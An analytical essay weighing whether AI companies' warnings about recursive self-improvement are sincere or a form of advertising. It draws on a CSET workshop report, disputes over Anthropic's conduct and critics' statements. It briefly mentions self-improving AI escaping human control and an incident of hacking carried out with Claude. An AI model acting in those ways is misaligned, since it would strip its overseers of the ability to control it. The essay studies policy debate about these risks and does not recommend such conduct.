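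Participants were split on red lines. A forecaster said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to catch. Anthropic's repeated rewording of its research threshold illustrates the problem. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or thought a red line would block useful work if drawn too early and be useless if drawn too late. A former company researcher defended red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost everyone liked transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits.

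### Why the evidence may not settle the argument

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a private workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held over a day and a half in July 2025. People from AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits discussed how far the automation of AI research could go. Participants in a private workshop can speak frankly and work out why they disagree, but their discussion doesn't show how common each view is, and outsiders can't check who said what.

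The participants confirmed that companies' heavy use of AI in research was real and "not merely marketing hype". One company employee had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. But participants disagreed about what this would lead to, and the report describes four possibilities.

| Model | What AI takes over | What happens to progress | What people still do |
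|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A growing share of research, and eventually all of it | A 20% boost becomes tenfold, then a hundredfold and more | Almost nothing |
| Fizzle | A growing share | It levels off fairly early, because the gains are too small to drive further gains | Less and less |
| Amdahl's law | Some activities, such as coding and running experiments | It stays manageable, held back by everything else | The parts AI can't do |
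| Expanding pie | Some activities, while new kinds of work keep appearing | It may be very fast | The newest and hardest work |

In the early stages of all four forecasts, AI does a growing share of the work. People who expect slow progress and people who expect fast progress can therefore both fit Anthropic's report that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's code into their forecasts. The report gives the example of AI models that struggle with a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress attribute this to a basic limit on the models' intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame poor software tools that somebody will soon fix. Toner and colleagues concluded that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out.

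If nobody can yet show that self-improvement isn't close, a company can exaggerate how close it is with little risk of being caught.

Participants broadly agreed that an explosion was possible and that governments should prepare for one, but they didn't settle on strong recommendations. They were most interested in better information. The report suggests tracking how companies divide their research spending, how large the tasks they delegate to AI are, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. Companies could disclose the details to the government and a summary to the public, and employees could get legal protection for reporting dangers that aren't illegal. Some participants with government experience valued what companies already shared informally. A strict legal duty might put a company's lawyers in charge of that information and reduce what officials hear.

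The report also notes that companies may share information selectively "to support certain narratives in order to attract investment". This is a reason both to want disclosure rules and to be careful with the figures companies have published so far.

### Three explanations

A company that warns about its own product may be sincerely worried, or it may be advertising. It may also be worried but keep developing the product because it doesn't want to fall behind. These explanations predict different behaviour.

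| Explanation | When the company warns | Whom it warns | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern | When evidence of danger grows | Anyone who could act on it, including investors | Something valuable, even if rivals give up nothing |
| Advertisement | Near fundraising and launches | People who might buy the product or the shares | Little, or no more than the publicity is worth |
| Mixed motives under competition | At both kinds of moment | Everyone, with a different emphasis for each audience | Only what it can spare without losing its place |

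**Timing.** Anthropic published its June 2026 essay three days after confidentially filing to sell shares. That looks like advertising, but it proves little because AI companies raise money so often. Suppose a company raises money every six months and a critic suspects any warning issued within two months before or after a funding round. Those periods cover four months out of every six, so the critic would suspect two-thirds of warnings issued on random dates. Some statements also don't fit the advertising explanation. Amodei published his second essay on pacing twelve days after Anthropic had priced its shares, and Altman played down regulation in May 2025, although OpenAI needed a great deal of money then too.

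Anthropic's upbeat investor roadshow differed from its appeals to governments, which is consistent with mixed motives. But if the warnings were advertising, we would expect Anthropic to have told investors that its safety stance was good for business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic instead warned in its prospectus that the stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies routinely list possible risks in a prospectus, so this is only modest evidence that warning hurts Anthropic's business.

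A sacrifice is evidence of a company's sincerity only if the company loses more from it than it gains. Suppose a delay loses a company $300 million in sales, but the resulting reputation for caution brings in $400 million through customers, recruits and investors. A company that didn't believe in the danger would also delay, because it would gain $100 million overall.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an October exchange in which both sides made lists. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed nine things that he thought didn't fit Anthropic's warnings. They included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research, and a compliance framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally. He also listed a letter to Congress attributing hacking by Claude to a misconfiguration, which Anthropic later walked back.

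Amodei replied that the business decisions were ordinary and came before his call for pacing, and that the policy changes gave Anthropic flexibility it needed. He accepted that the company could have handled some of the rest better, including the letter. He listed steps Anthropic had taken for safety at a commercial cost, such as supporting California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, filtering biological questions aggressively, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these were expensive, but thought that in several cases Anthropic had been forced to act for other reasons.

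Amodei's list is decent evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety in general. It is much weaker evidence about self-improvement, because the delayed release and almost all the other items don't limit how Anthropic uses AI to build AI. Refusing Chinese customers costs revenue, but it also keeps a useful tool from competitors. Anthropic announced its first restrictions on its own automated research a month later, and they were short.

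Individual employees have made clearer sacrifices. In September an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated departures or mass statements from frontier laboratories since 2023. A person who gives up a job over a danger probably believes the danger is real. But Coxon left because he thought the companies were racing despite the danger, so his resignation is better evidence that the staff are sincere than that the company is.

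The explanation that companies have mixed motives fits this record best, partly because it would fit almost any combination of warnings and continued work. It would fail if a company carried on after its rivals had verifiably stopped, but so far nobody has been able to test this.

### The case that companies inflate the danger

A warning that is also a boast about the product can win over both investors and governments. Investors hear that they should buy in before the leading company gets far ahead, and governments hear that only a few laboratories understand the problem well enough to help solve it.

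The technology news site Techzine argued that the figures in Anthropic's June essay were loose data points that showed no clear path from chatbots to self-improvement, and that people had done much of the work of making the models useful. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport called recursive self-improvement a "trope" that futurists have peddled since the 1960s. In his view, it lets companies discuss frightening scenarios without dealing with the technical details.

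Scholars have described how such stories might bring companies power. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that tales of salvation and apocalypse work together because both make advanced AI seem urgent and unavoidable. It says these tales also draw attention away from present harms and help justify leaving control with a few people. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared optimistic essays that Altman and Amodei published in autumn 2024. He found that both admitted real risks but made them part of a hopeful story in which companies like theirs were indispensable. Barkett argues that by writing such essays, executives not only send signals to investors and regulators but also help create the role of trusted guide to humanity's future, which they then take on.

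Barkett's argument explains why a sincere executive and a cynical one might write much the same essay, so readers can't tell them apart by close reading. He studied only two documents and, as he says, his method doesn't show whether they persuaded readers.

The hype argument has become harder to sustain since June. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That estimate is much more than a loose collection of data points, though it doesn't prove that full self-improvement is coming. The political claim has a weakness too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that technology executives probably dominate public debate because they were already rich and powerful, and that talk of catastrophe strengthens the case for regulating them.

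An inflated claim can also come true. Barkett draws on the sociology of expectations, which studies how promises about a technology attract the money and talent that help fulfill them. If investors pay for more chips because they believe Claude will soon find compute multipliers by itself, Anthropic can use those chips to train a Claude that does. Newport thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, but he also thinks people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race to it will care less about the damage they do on the way.

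### The case that the danger is real and Anthropic is racing towards it

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which includes the line "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers' charges include pitching self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropping the unilateral commitment to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

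The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. A few have businesses of their own to promote, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company.

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, gave a fuller argument the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He wrote that AI executives admit a sizable chance that their technology will destroy humanity, and excuse themselves by saying they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others. Soares wasn't sure whether that could ever justify taking part, but he was confident that anyone who makes this argument must do everything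 possible to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to race. He thought Anthropic had not done this, and that its chief executive wouldn't even state the danger plainly. When a television interviewer asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject and later said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

Days earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport treated such remarks from Anthropic's staff as more shocking than the resignation that prompted them.

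### The two criticisms conflict

If self-improving AI is a sales story, Anthropic did little harm by dropping its pledge to halt, and governments should mostly ignore its warnings. If the danger is real, the warnings are a public service, and Anthropic is at fault for not acting on them. Techzine thinks the company overstates the danger, while Soares thinks Amodei understates it. They can't both be right about the same risk, but Anthropic could exaggerate how soon self-improvement will arrive while playing down the consequences.

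The wording of the November statement avoids this conflict. The signatories agree that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI, but not necessarily that the warning is correct. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI hype, can sign because he objects to a company profiting from its own warnings, and Soares can sign because he fears extinction. The coalition therefore shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but its size is not evidence that self-improving AI is dangerous.

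The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre leads, has taken the second view throughout, believing Anthropic's warning and wanting the company to act on it. In June, it responded to Anthropic's essay by warning of "a runaway to superintelligence" and recalling its own 2023 call for a pause. In November, it called Anthropic the guiltiest of the AI companies.

Anthropic answers the charge of hype by saying that it has made sacrifices for its beliefs and has been careful with its claims. The caveats in its June essay support the second point. The company answers the charge of racing with Amodei's argument for setting an example while working at the frontier of AI, which he calls a "race to the top". Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have also denied that safety and capability inherently conflict. Fortune (2026) reported their view that stronger models usually follow users' intentions better,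 although the consequences can be worse when they don't.

These answers are hard to give together. Anthropic has to rebut the first charge by insisting that the danger is grave, and the second by insisting that it can manage that danger well enough to continue. Both claims could be true, but the critics who fear the technology most doubt that Anthropic's methods work.

### What nobody has counted

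*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reports that there is still relatively little large-scale research on how people talk about AI. Much of it covers newspapers and public opinion. The closest thing to a history of one company's language is *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), in which Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025.

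| Words counted | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" and "safety" | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| "Risk" | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| "Ethics" and related words | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

OpenAI used the vocabulary of safety and risk about ten times as often in 2024 as in 2022. These are raw totals, which also rise when a company publishes more, and "safe" is as useful in an advertisement as in a warning, so the increase doesn't necessarily show a turn towards warning. The researchers who counted the words didn't track self-improvement. They found that OpenAI had changed the label on its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety", so archived copies would be a more reliable source for anyone repeating the count.

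No study seems to have systematically categorized what several companies said about self-improvement over time. Researchers could collect every prospectus, product page, policy and speech from these companies, remove the names and dates, and have at least two people label each passage independently. The labels would record which kind of self-improvement the company meant, whether it presented it as a benefit or a risk, and whether it promised to do anything. Researchers could then compare the labels with funding dates to see whether companies warn more often than chance would predict when they need money.

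Researchers could test the advertising explanation more directly by giving professional investors the same pitch for an AI company, adding a warning about loss of control for a randomly chosen half, and asking everyone what the company is worth.
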